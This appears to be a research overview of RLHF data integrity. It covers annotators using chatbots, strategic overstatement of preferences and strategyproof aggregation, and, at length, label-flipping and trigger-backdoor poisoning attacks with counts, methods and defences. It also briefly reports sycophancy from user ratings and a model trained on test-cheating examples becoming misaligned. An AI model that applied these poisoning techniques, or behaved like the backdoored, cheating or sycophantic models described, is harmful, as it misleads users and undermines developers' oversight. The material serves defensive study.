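Low pay can't fully explain cheating. International Business Times mentions reported rates above $50 an hour for some of the OpenAI work, and Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on studies that paid more. But the better-paid studies may have been harder, so this does not mean that raising pay for the same task would increase cheating.

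Attempts to catch cheats can also exclude honest annotators. According to Landymore, some of Scale's memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from entire countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela.

The documents for the OpenAI projects told reviewers not to use AI detectors because the detectors are unreliable. Reviewers instead had to judge the overall pattern, looking for signs such as repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. An experienced annotator who writes fluently and works quickly could show all of these signs without using AI. Velutharambath and colleagues raise the same concern about academic studies, where 17 of the 44 researchers who suspected AI use had blocked workers, usually without proof.

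None of these sources gives the number of mistaken bans, and a company would struggle to count them because it rarely knows for certain who used a chatbot. According to the OpenAI project documents, reviewers were also told not to explain why they suspected someone, in case cheats learned what to hide, so an honest annotator who loses work this way has no specific accusation to answer.

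## Can annotators steer a model by overstating what they want?

In theory, annotators who care how the finished model behaves can often move it towards what they want by reporting a stronger preference than they have, or a different one. Theorists have worked out when this benefits annotators and how to discourage it, but there seems to be no direct evidence of RLHF annotators doing it.

The problem matters most for projects that open feedback to the public for the sake of fairness. If overstatement works, people who understand the system have more influence than those who answer honestly.

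### Why averages invite overstatement

Suppose three people tell a developer how long a chatbot's answers should be. They want 100, 200 and 600 words, and the developer averages their reports to get 300. If the third person reports 1,500 instead, the average becomes 600, which is what that person wanted.

The developer could use the median, or middle report, which is 200. The third person cannot raise the median by reporting 1,500 or even 15,000, because 200 is still in the middle, and a report below 200 would only make the answers shorter. The table shows how many words each outcome is from what each person wants.

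| Rule and reports | Length | Wants 100 | Wants 200 | Wants 600 | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all honest | 300 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Average, third person reports 1,500 | 600 | 500 | 400 | 0 | 900 |
| Median | 200 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 500 |

The median removes any gain from overstating, but it also leaves the third person 100 words further from their preferred length than an honest average would. The total distance is smaller with the median, but the honest average can still be the better outcome if people mind large misses much more than small ones. The median also ignores how far away the third person is, and would still be 200 if that person wanted 6,000 words.

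Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) credits Hervé Moulin with the classic result that the median is strategyproof. This result holds when each person has one ideal point on a scale and likes outcomes less the further they are from it.

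The median does not protect against one person reporting from several accounts. If the third person reports 600 from three accounts, the five reports are 100, 200, 600, 600 and 600, and the median is 600. Preventing this would be hard for a project such as compar:IA, which lets people vote without an account.

### Overstating with a choice between two answers

Most annotators choose between answers instead of reporting a number, which leaves less room to exaggerate. They can still exaggerate by choosing more consistently than their actual preference warrants. Under the Bradley-Terry model, picking A over B 60% of the time implies a score gap of only about 0.4, but an annotator with that mild preference can make it look very strong by picking A every time.

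Annotators can also falsely mark down an answer that competes with their favourite. Suppose five annotators compare brief, detailed and rambling answers, and each labels all three pairs. Three like detailed answers best, two like brief answers best, and all five like rambling answers least. With honest labels, detailed answers win eight comparisons and brief ones win seven, so the reward model scores detailed answers highest. If the two who prefer brief answers falsely label rambling answers as better than detailed ones, detailed answers win only six comparisons. Brief answers then score highest, although most annotators prefer detailed ones.

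The Borda count, an election method that gives an option one point for each rival a voter ranks below it, is known to be vulnerable to voters who overstate their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences by Borda count.

Whether overstating works depends on what the developer does with the scores. It works if the finished model always gives the highest-scoring kind of answer. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analysed a model that chooses between two answers with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. They proved that pooled RLHF then has the same average effect on people as picking a random annotator for each question and following that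 person's choice. Under those conditions, annotators who want short answers would hurt themselves by overstating, because their false labels would make the model ramble more often. They would do best to choose the answer they prefer every time, which is what most projects ask for.

The proof requires that the training comparisons resemble the questions the model will face in use, and that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of the answers. Developers also often train with a weak drift penalty, which pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answers, so annotators can again gain by marking down rival answers.

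### What the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule is open to tactical voting. Their theorem covers rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and pick one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always picks one particular voter's favourite.

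Each condition is necessary. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof. The median is also strategyproof, but only on the assumption that some rankings never occur. For example, a person whose ideal length is 100 words is assumed not to prefer 600 words to 200. Some rules that use chance are strategyproof too. One is to follow a randomly chosen voter, who can do no better than name their real favourite. Gibbard later showed that every strategyproof rule using chance is a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options.

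A single RLHF comparison has two options, but the labels together determine a model that could behave in a vast number of ways. The theorem applies if people can rank those behaviours in any order, but other strategyproof rules become possible if their preferences depend on a few shared features. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a separate vote on each question the model may face. The theorem also proves only that someone could gain by misreporting in some situations, which may be rare or hard for an annotator to recognise.

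### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues applied this theory to annotators who want to influence the finished model. In their analysis, each annotator labels a fixed set of comparisons before training starts. An annotator's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as detail and warmth. Honest annotators choose according to their own weights, with the randomness of the Bradley-Terry model. Strategic annotators label according to made-up weights. The developer wants to maximise average satisfaction.

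A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can increase their expected satisfaction by labelling according to invented weights instead of honestly, whatever the others do. It is approximately strategyproof if misreporting can increase an annotator's expected satisfaction by at most a small amount, ε.

Under existing methods, an annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose one annotator values only detail and another only warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. A method that maximises total satisfaction picks A, which gives a total of 1 against B's 0.75. Now suppose the first annotator labels as though they disliked warmth as much as they value detail. The two annotators' weights for warmth cancel out, and the method picks B. The first annotator's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls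 from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to protect the least satisfied annotator.

In a more extreme example, one annotator makes the model almost worthless to everyone by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. The example is contrived because the fake preference has as much weight as all the other annotators' real preferences combined.

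Preventing such lies completely can do just as much harm. With k annotators, any strategyproof method sometimes achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, which is 1% for 100 annotators. The proof treats training as an election, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies. For example, one annotator might like answer A very slightly more than B, while the other 99 love B and get almost nothing from A. If the first annotator is the dictator, whose preference alone decides the outcome, the method must choose A, although B would have satisfied all 100. Kleine Buening and colleagues specify in the NeurIPS version that this is a worst case.

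Real preferences may make it less harmful to follow a randomly chosen person. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this rule on people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and calculated that it lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare in all four cases. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. The rule does badly when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, a pattern absent from these datasets. However, the researchers had to infer how strongly people felt from their choices, and they reduced the chatbot answers to 15 features.

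### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that best fits an annotator's labels. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately from that person's labels.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate, which is narrower for people who have labelled more.
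3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, and repeat this for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Judge each possible model by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the model that does best on that test.

An annotator who exaggerates the importance of warmth has no more effect on the median than the person who wanted 600 words. Leaving aside logarithmic terms, the guarantee is

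gain from misreporting ≤ constant × κ × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each annotator labels. The coverage term κ is small if those comparisons provide information about everything that a trained model might do. Four times as many labels per person halve the limit on what a liar can gain.

The finished model can also fall short of the best possible one. The upper limit on this shortfall has one part that shrinks as annotators join and another that is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of labels from each. To keep the second part from growing, a project with ten times as many annotators would need 100 times as many labels from each, or 1,000 times as many in total. The method may do better in practice than this limit suggests, but it does not look cheap for a public project with many occasional visitors.

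The guarantees also require the developer to know which features matter and to be able to adjust each one independently, for example by adding detail without adding length. These conditions let the method avoid the 1/k result. The median weight must also approach the average weight as more people take part, which may not happen if opinion is lopsided. If 60% of people give humour a weight of −1 and 40% give it +4, the average is +1 but the median is −1. The method would then avoid jokes however many people took part, even though jokes would raise average satisfaction.

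The March 2025 paper is entirely theoretical, with no trained language model and no human annotators. Its method requires knowing who supplied each label, so it can't be used with public datasets that omit this information, such as OpenAssistant's second release.

### Making people pay for their influence

Another way to encourage honesty is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism from economics, which charges people for the effect their report has on everyone else. In the example about length, suppose each person loses the equivalent of $1 from a miss of 100 words, $4 from 200 words, $9 from 300 words, and so on with the square of the distance.

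Without the third person, the average would be 150 words, and the other two would lose $0.25 each. If the third person honestly reports 600, the average is 300, and the other two lose $4 and $1. The third person pays the $4.50 increase in their combined loss and also loses $9 because the answers are too short, for a total of $13.50. Reporting 1,500 would give the third person the length they want, but the other two would lose $25 and $16, so the charge would be $40.50. Honest reporting costs the third person less, so the developer can keep using the average.

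Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapted VCG for groups that share one tuned model, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and supplies a reward model. The researchers simulated two groups with Llama-2 7B. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without charges, a group benefited from exaggerating its size or from reporting preferences more opposed to the other group's than they were. With charges, honest reporting served each group best in every case they tested. Because the groups were reward models, the experiment confirms that the arithmetic works but doesn't show that people would respond to the charges.

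Calculating the charges exactly requires an extra training run for each group, to find out what the model would have been like without it. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Reusing saved versions from the main run takes almost no extra computation but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, but the developer may sometimes have to pay a group.

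*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes similar charges for individual annotators who report probabilities. In its example, one annotator gives the first answer a 60% chance of being better, and everyone else gives it 20%. The system takes the lowest probability that anyone assigns to each answer and rescales the two to add up to 100%, which gives the first answer 33%. By claiming 87%, the lone annotator can raise the result to 60%, however many other annotators there are. The paper suggests that governments could impose the charges as a tax, or that AI companies could build them into annotators' pay.

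Charges suit a few organisations that already have contracts with the developer. They make little sense for unpaid volunteers, who would have to pay to take part. People with the most unusual opinions would often pay the most, so charges could drive away the people a fairness project hopes to hear from.

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) avoids payments by making each annotator's influence depend on accuracy. Annotators report probabilities, and after each round the system reduces their weight in proportion to their squared error. If an annotator is 70% sure that A is better, their expected squared error is 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they claim certainty. Over time, the most accurate annotators gain the most influence.

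This approach needs a correct answer to check against. The 2024 simulation used randomly generated preferences and outcomes, and the 2026 version relies on tasks such as predicting traffic, where road sensors later record the actual traffic. There is no such measurement for whether a chatbot should be brief. The 2024 paper also shows that the median works only if annotators care about the result. If they want the system to pick their own report, they do better by submitting their guess of the median.

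### Do annotators do this in practice?

Annotators need little knowledge to overstate crudely what they want. In the example about length, the third person can report any preference between 600 and 2,400 words and do at least as well as by being honest. Marking down a rival answer takes more knowledge, because annotators have to know which rival is strong and how the developer will use the scores. Many paid annotators do not even know how reviewers judge their work. OpenAssistant's volunteers could read the project's guidelines, but there were so many volunteers that most had little individual influence. The heaviest contributors, or an organised group, would have had more to gain.

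Developers may have good reasons to tell annotators more about a model. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends telling them about the model's limitations and showing them its current behaviour, because their beliefs about what it can do affect their labels. The paper adds that this may show annotators how their preferences influence training, which a tactical annotator would also want to know.

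Some experiments show that people use feedback to shape a learner's behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), participants trained a virtual dog after being told it was already bad, alright or good at its task. They tended to give the same action positive feedback if they had been told the dog was bad, and negative feedback otherwise. Their feedback was closer to teaching than to a fixed rating of the action, though it wasn't dishonest.

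The closest evidence of tactical behaviour comes from music recommendation. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) asked 750 people to use a custom music player. Participants told that the system learned mainly from likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it learned mainly from listening time. Behaviour also changed when people expected personal recommendations at the end. Pressing a button more often can be honest, but in a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they adapted their behaviour to influence real platforms. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many similar recommendations.

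People have more reason to overstate what they want to a recommender, which responds to them personally, than to a chatbot that thousands of annotators help to train. The contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers described making AI worse rather than moving it towards a preference, so that case is not an example either.

No published experiment seems to have given RLHF annotators a stake in the finished model and measured whether they misreport, although a small study could easily have escaped notice. Cen and colleagues' design would be easy to adapt. A random half of the annotators could learn that they will use the model trained on their labels, and researchers could check whether that half chooses differently.

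## How few false labels does it take to change a model?

Attackers in published experiments have changed a model's behaviour by falsifying as little as 0.3% of its preference data, although most successful attacks used 3–5%. The number of false labels needed depends mainly on how much honestly labelled data covers the same question.

### Why a small share is enough

Careless annotators spread their errors over the whole dataset, but an attacker poisoning the data can aim every false label at one subject. Suppose 100 of a developer's 10,000 comparisons concern a particular medicine, and all 100 labels favour the accurate answer. An attacker who flips 80 of them changes only 0.8% of the dataset, but 80% of the labels on the medicine now favour the inaccurate answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, inaccurate answers about the medicine then score 1.39 points higher than accurate ones. If the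 same 80 errors had fallen at random, on average fewer than one would have concerned the medicine.

An attacker needs to flip fewer labels when honest annotators disagree. If only 73 of the 100 labels had favoured the accurate answer, flipping 46 of those 73 would have left 27 in favour and 73 against. Those 46 labels are less than half a percent of the data.

The usual accuracy test on unseen comparisons would probably miss this. If 1% of the test comparisons concern the medicine, a reward model that gets them all wrong loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

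Real reward models generalise from one subject to another, so honest comparisons about other medicines might offer some protection. Experiments are needed to measure how much, and they differ mainly in what the attacker can change. An annotator can flip labels but can't alter the answers. Someone who contributes or publishes whole examples also controls the prompts and answers, and whoever runs the training software can change anything.

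### Flipping labels

The 0.3% figure comes from *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It amounts to roughly 90 labels in a public set of about 30,000 comparisons labelled for harmlessness. Flipping those labels raised the answer that a clean LLaMA-7B reward model scored lowest above every other answer. The reverse attack, which pushed the best answer to the bottom, worked equally well. The reward model's overall accuracy barely changed in either case.

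This is an extreme case, partly because many of the dataset's comparisons contain identical or very similar answers, so 90 labels can cover much of what the data contains about one answer. The researchers also had the resources for only one run of the language model experiment. On product reviews, flipping 1% of the labels gave a success rate of 60–70%, and on two simulated robot tasks, flipping even 10% gave a rate only a little over 50%.

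The attack also remained effective after the rest of the RLHF process. For a randomly chosen target, the tuned language model gave the attacker's answer 93% of the time when 1% of labels were flipped, and 99% of the time when 5% were flipped. Without the attack, it did so less than 1% of the time.

Changing a general behaviour, such as answer length, takes many more flipped labels. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to make LLaMA-7B write longer answers, which would raise costs for anyone paying by the token. They flipped 5% of about 330,000 comparisons (some 16,500 labels), choosing from pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter answer. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and the poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's for 73% of test prompts.

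The side effects depended on how carefully the researchers chose the labels. With the more careful selection, harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. When the researchers instead picked 5% of the data at random from the eligible pairs, answers grew to only 74 tokens, but harmful answers rose to 13.7%. The more selective attack was therefore stronger and harder to notice.

Wang and colleagues also tried to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, in this case a common question word. The poisoned model wrote longer answers than the clean one for 70% of prompts with the trigger, but also for 54% of prompts without it. Without the trigger, the share of harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, an increase that a developer testing for safety might well have noticed.

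### The fewest flips that would work

Attacks like this can use more flips than they need. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, analysed a reward model that scores answers as a weighted sum of features. If the features stay fixed during training, the labels affect the result only through one total:

total = sum over all comparisons of (share of labels for A) × (features of A − features of B)

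Two sets of labels with the same total produce the same reward model. When a dataset has many more comparisons than the model has features, many different sets of labels have the same total, and an attacker can look for the set closest to the honest labels.

Kusaka and colleagues applied this to the 5% attack from *RLHFPoison*, using DPO and three models with up to 13 billion parameters. On a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, they cut the number of flips by 8–13% with little loss of effect. On HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, they cut it by 20–30%, but the effect was weaker. With Phi-3.5-mini, for example, the attack used about 5,600 flips instead of 8,000 and lengthened answers by 27% instead of 55%.

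They found no saving on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, because the models had more features than there were comparisons to train on. That gives a small team little protection, since 5% of such a dataset is fewer than 200 labels.

The mathematics also gives a lower limit on the number of flips. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied DPO on similarly simplified models. They proved that flipping a label shifts the training update by a fixed amount, which is at most 2β, where β is the setting from the drift penalty. It follows that

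number of flips ≥ G / (2β)

where G measures how strongly the honest data pulls the model away from the attacker's target. If G is 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. Even 100 may not be enough, because someone who can only flip existing labels may find no combination that leads to the target.

### Adding or rewriting examples

An attacker who adds false comparisons needs more of them than one who flips existing labels, because the honest comparisons stay in the data. In the medicine example, flipping 80 of the 100 honest labels made the false ones outnumber the honest ones by four to one, whereas an attacker would have to add 400 false comparisons to reach the same ratio. However, an attacker who adds comparisons can also write the answers and put a trigger in the prompts.

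*Best-of-Venom* (2024) tested adding poisoned examples to HH-RLHF and to a set of Reddit-style comparisons based on users' votes. For HH-RLHF, 2,000 poisoned pairs made up 4.6% of the preference data, and poisoned examples also made up 2.3% of the data for supervised fine-tuning. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) describe how this kind of attack causes the reward model to give higher scores to texts that contain chosen keywords, which then leads the tuned model to write with the attacker's preferred sentiment whenever a prompt mentions those keywords.

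*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest comparison, covering 21 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one attack, the researchers altered 3% of the HH-RLHF dataset by adding a short trigger sentence to the prompts and using a language model to rewrite the preferred answers to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. They then counted how often the tuned models mentioned the chosen subject when the trigger was present.

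The attack's effect varied widely with the model and the subject. Averaged over the four subjects, it raised the rate of mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B but by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. In Llama-3-8B, the rate rose by 86 points for Trump but by only 6 for Tesla. A team therefore can't judge its own risk from a test on a different model, or even on the same model with a different subject.

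In a second attack, Fu and colleagues swapped the labels on 5% of UltraFeedback, or 3,098 pairs, and added the trigger to those prompts. With the trigger present, the models' helpfulness scores fell by 21–58% and their honesty scores by less than 12%. In both attacks, most models behaved almost normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing would have shown little of this effect.

Some backdoors responded to more than the exact trigger. In one test, the researchers put the year 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned prompts and an earlier year in the clean ones. The models' answers also became less helpful when the prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027, years that had not appeared in training. Searching the data for suspicious phrases would not have revealed every prompt that set off the behaviour.

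The attacks could also make the rest of the answer less helpful. GPT-4o-mini judged answers from the clean version of Qwen-1.5-14B more helpful than the dataset's preferred ones 58% of the time. After the attack that inserted mentions of Trump, that share fell to 26% for prompts with the trigger. Phi-2, which was less vulnerable to the attacks, showed no such loss.

### Tampering with the training software

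A small team can check every label and still train on false ones if the software changes them afterwards. Entezami and Naseh built a malicious training platform to simulate this, and they do not accuse any real tool of tampering.

In the attack scenario, a user who wants a model to produce less hate speech supplies 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF. A classifier hidden in the platform finds the comparisons that contain hate speech, about a quarter of the total, and the platform flips some or all of their labels. The platform works normally for users whose data doesn't involve the topic the attacker is targeting, so most customers would have no reason to complain.

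The researchers flipped between 25% and 100% of the targeted labels, or 6–25% of the dataset. Few annotators could falsify that many labels, but software can do it at no extra cost. When the researchers flipped all the targeted labels, one small reward model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1%, and another's fell from 66.7% to 63.4%. When they flipped a quarter, accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points, which a team could easily put down to an unlucky run.

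Entezami and Naseh then used these reward models to tune three versions of GPT-2, the largest with 762 million parameters. A clean reward model generally scored the tuned models' answers lower than answers from an untampered run, even when the platform had flipped only a quarter of the targeted labels. This is weaker evidence than the drop in accuracy, because the clean reward model predicted human choices only about two-thirds of the time and no people judged the answers.

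The attack matters for small teams because they depend on shared tools. Few users read the code of open-source tools such as TRL, and customers of a hosted service usually can't see the code that runs. Re-reading the original labels wouldn't reveal the attack, because the user's own copy remains correct. A better test would be to download the finished reward model and use software from a different source to check whether it agrees with the team's labels on each sensitive subject. Entezami and Naseh did not test any defence.

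### Does the share or the number matter?

The table gives both figures for several of these attacks. The counts are approximate where the researchers reported only a percentage.

| Study | False labels or examples | Share of data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 90 | 0.3% | One chosen answer gets the top score |
| Fu and colleagues (UltraFeedback) | 3,098 | 5% | Helpfulness falls 21–58% when the trigger is present |
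| Kusaka and colleagues (Phi-3.5-mini, HH-RLHF) | 5,600 | 3.5% | Answers are 27% longer |
| Wang and colleagues | 16,500 | 5% | Answers are 36% longer |
| Entezami and Naseh | 390–1,550 | 6–25% | Answers score lower on a clean reward model |

The balance between false and honest labels on the same question predicts the effect better than either number. In the medicine example, adding 10,000 honest comparisons about other subjects would halve the share of false labels to 0.4%, but the model would still learn to prefer the inaccurate answer about the medicine. Adding 300 honest comparisons about the medicine would correct this, because 320 labels would then favour the accurate answer and 80 the inaccurate one.

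Response length is relevant to nearly every comparison, so an attacker trying to change it must outweigh a lot of honest data. This may be why Wang and colleagues needed to flip thousands of labels, while Wu and colleagues needed to flip only about 90 to promote one answer.

Earlier studies differ on whether the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) cite two of them. In one, about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data the training set contained. In the other, an RLHF study, a backdoor meant to work on any harmful request failed when attackers poisoned less than about 5% of the preference data. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of added comparisons must grow in proportion to the dataset.

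Competition from honest data could explain part of this difference. If no honest example contains the trigger, nothing in the clean data directly contradicts the backdoor, so a fixed number of poisoned examples may be enough. But the RLHF backdoor also used a trigger and still needed about 5%, possibly because false preference labels reach the language model only through the reward model. Wang and colleagues suggest that this weakened their attack.

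Fu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5% and found that the rate of mentions grew roughly exponentially. For Tesla, each extra percentage point multiplied the rate by about 2.6 in Phi-2 and 4.2 in Llama-3-8B. The exponential fit doesn't always predict well. For Qwen-1.5-14B with 3% of the data poisoned, it gives a rate of about 6%, but the main experiment found about 65%. Because the dataset stayed the same size, the share and the number of poisoned examples rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

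### When clean data helps the attacker

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions. It never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael.

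Next, they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and disappeared when all of them were poisoned.

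The likely explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. Every one contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the model can associate the hidden German signal with the task. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, and the association has no visible effect. The clean lists show the same task without the German signal, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model:

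strength of backdoor = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. With only 250 poisoned examples, the same clean data gives 0.14, so clean data can't make up for having too few poisoned examples. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples.

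The effect extends beyond hidden signals in numbers. The researchers fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael received obsolete bird names. At most 10% of the models' answers to Michael then had a 19th-century character. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names raised that share to 72% in Qwen3-8B and 77% in Gemma-3-4B.

A third experiment used examples of a model cheating on tests, each with an instruction that encouraged it to cheat. After training on these alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned (for instance, harmful or hostile to people) when that instruction was present. When 80% of the examples were clean, the figure was 15.7%. With an ordinary instruction, it stayed at 4.5%.

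Not all clean data helped the attacker. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German backdoor did not appear. In the cheating experiment, replacing the clean examples with mathematics problems lowered the rate to 6.0%.

The researchers fine-tuned models on example answers instead of preference labels, so these experiments don't show that the same thing happens in RLHF. The models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers built the datasets to test the effect. But the results cast doubt on the practice of checking a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone. A team could find nothing wrong this way, then create a backdoor by adding the batch to its main dataset.

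The advice to add honest data on the subject of an attack is also less useful when the false labels apply only to prompts with a trigger. In the medicine example, 300 more honest labels help because they contradict the false ones. Honest comparisons without the trigger don't contradict false labels that depend on it, and could conceivably help the model learn to use the trigger.

### Defences that researchers have tried

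Most of the defences in these studies failed or had serious side effects. Wu and colleagues tried removing comparisons with unusual features, removing those that an initial reward model predicted worst, and using a privacy technique that randomises labels and then corrects for the randomness. None of these made much difference in the language model experiment, even with only 0.3% of the labels flipped. The privacy technique worked better on product reviews, where it cut the success rate of an attack on 10% of the labels from 100% to about 60% for attacks promoting an item and to 40% for attacks demoting one.

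Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of comparisons that their reward model fit worst. The average answer fell from 86 tokens to 77, but harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. One reason may be that a reward model also fits honest labels on difficult cases poorly. Fu and colleagues tried a version of DPO meant to tolerate label noise, but it reduced the average effect of their attack on HH-RLHF only from 30.0 to 28.6 points.

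*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a different way to guard against false labels, without trying to identify them. In the paper's simplified models, a developer can calculate how much flipping any comparison's label would change the training update without knowing whether the label is true. The developer chooses K, the maximum number of flips to guard against, and deletes the K comparisons whose flips would change the update most. A gentler version gives these comparisons less weight instead of deleting them.

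Suppose an attacker can flip at most 100 labels. If flipping each of the most influential comparisons would shift the total update by 0.2, 100 flips could shift it by 20. If those comparisons are deleted and flipping any remaining one would shift the update by no more than 0.05, 100 flips can shift it by at most 5. Yang and colleagues use this limit to guarantee that the finished model stays within a certain distance of one trained on clean data.

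The guarantee requires deleting comparisons that may be honest and are often informative. The developer also has to guess the cap, and any guess above zero removes data even when there is no attack. The method works best against attackers who concentrate on the most influential comparisons. Someone targeting a rare subject might flip comparisons that the filter keeps, and if the filter instead deletes everything on that subject, the model can't learn from the honest comparisons either. The guarantee covers only the simplified models, though the researchers also ran preliminary tests on small neural networks.

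### Could someone do this to a real project?

A few malicious annotators may be able to supply enough false labels for an attack. Wu and colleagues point out that 70 annotators labelled the full version of their safety dataset, so four malicious ones could falsify nearly 6% of it. They recommend hiring more annotators, giving each a smaller share of the work, and taking a majority vote on each comparison. If the developer assigned three of those 70 people at random to each comparison, the four malicious annotators would form a majority on only about 0.7% of comparisons.

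Random assignment would also stop the attackers from choosing their targets. In most of the experiments, the attacker had the entire dataset and could choose which labels to flip, but an annotator normally sees only the comparisons that arrive in the queue. Wu and colleagues found that success fell fairly slowly when the attacker knew only part of the data, but they tested this on simulated robots and Atari games, not on a language model.

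People who publish datasets or run training services have full access, so these experiments describe their position more closely. Ordinary users who rate a chatbot's answers have much less access, although they can choose their own prompts.

The largest model in any of these experiments had 14 billion parameters. A small team can now pay to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 200 times as large. *PoisonBench* gives no reason to assume that size protects a model, but its results are too irregular to predict what would happen at that scale.

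In all of these studies, the researchers falsified the data themselves, and none documents an attack on a deployed system. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack could easily go unnoticed.

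## What happens when the public's clicks become the labels?

Ratings from a chatbot's own users and votes on public comparison sites are the cheapest human preference labels. The people who supply them are unpaid, ask their own questions and often know better than a hired annotator what they wanted to find out. But developers have little control over who clicks, or why. Honest ratings probably helped make one version of ChatGPT sycophantic. In experiments, an attacker who could only write prompts and rate answers planted false statements in a small model. In simulations, a few hundred to a few thousand false votes moved models up a public ranking whose data also goes to AI developers.

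### Training on a single rating

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer, but the Bradley-Terry model needs two answers to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed comparing each rated answer with the model's overall drift from its starting version. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point.

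As in DPO, the score of an answer measures how much more likely tuning has made it, except that KTO leaves β out of the score and applies it later:

score = log(probability now / probability at the start)

The reference point is an estimate of how far the model has drifted across its answers in general. For a thumbs-up, the loss is

loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score − reference point)))

For a thumbs-down, the score and the reference point swap places in the loss formula. If β is 0.5, the reference point is 0.3, and tuning has made an answer ten times as likely (a score of 2.3), the loss is 0.27 for a thumbs-up and 0.73 for a thumbs-down. Crude changes that raise the score of a liked answer also tend to raise the reference point, so the model has to learn what distinguishes liked answers.

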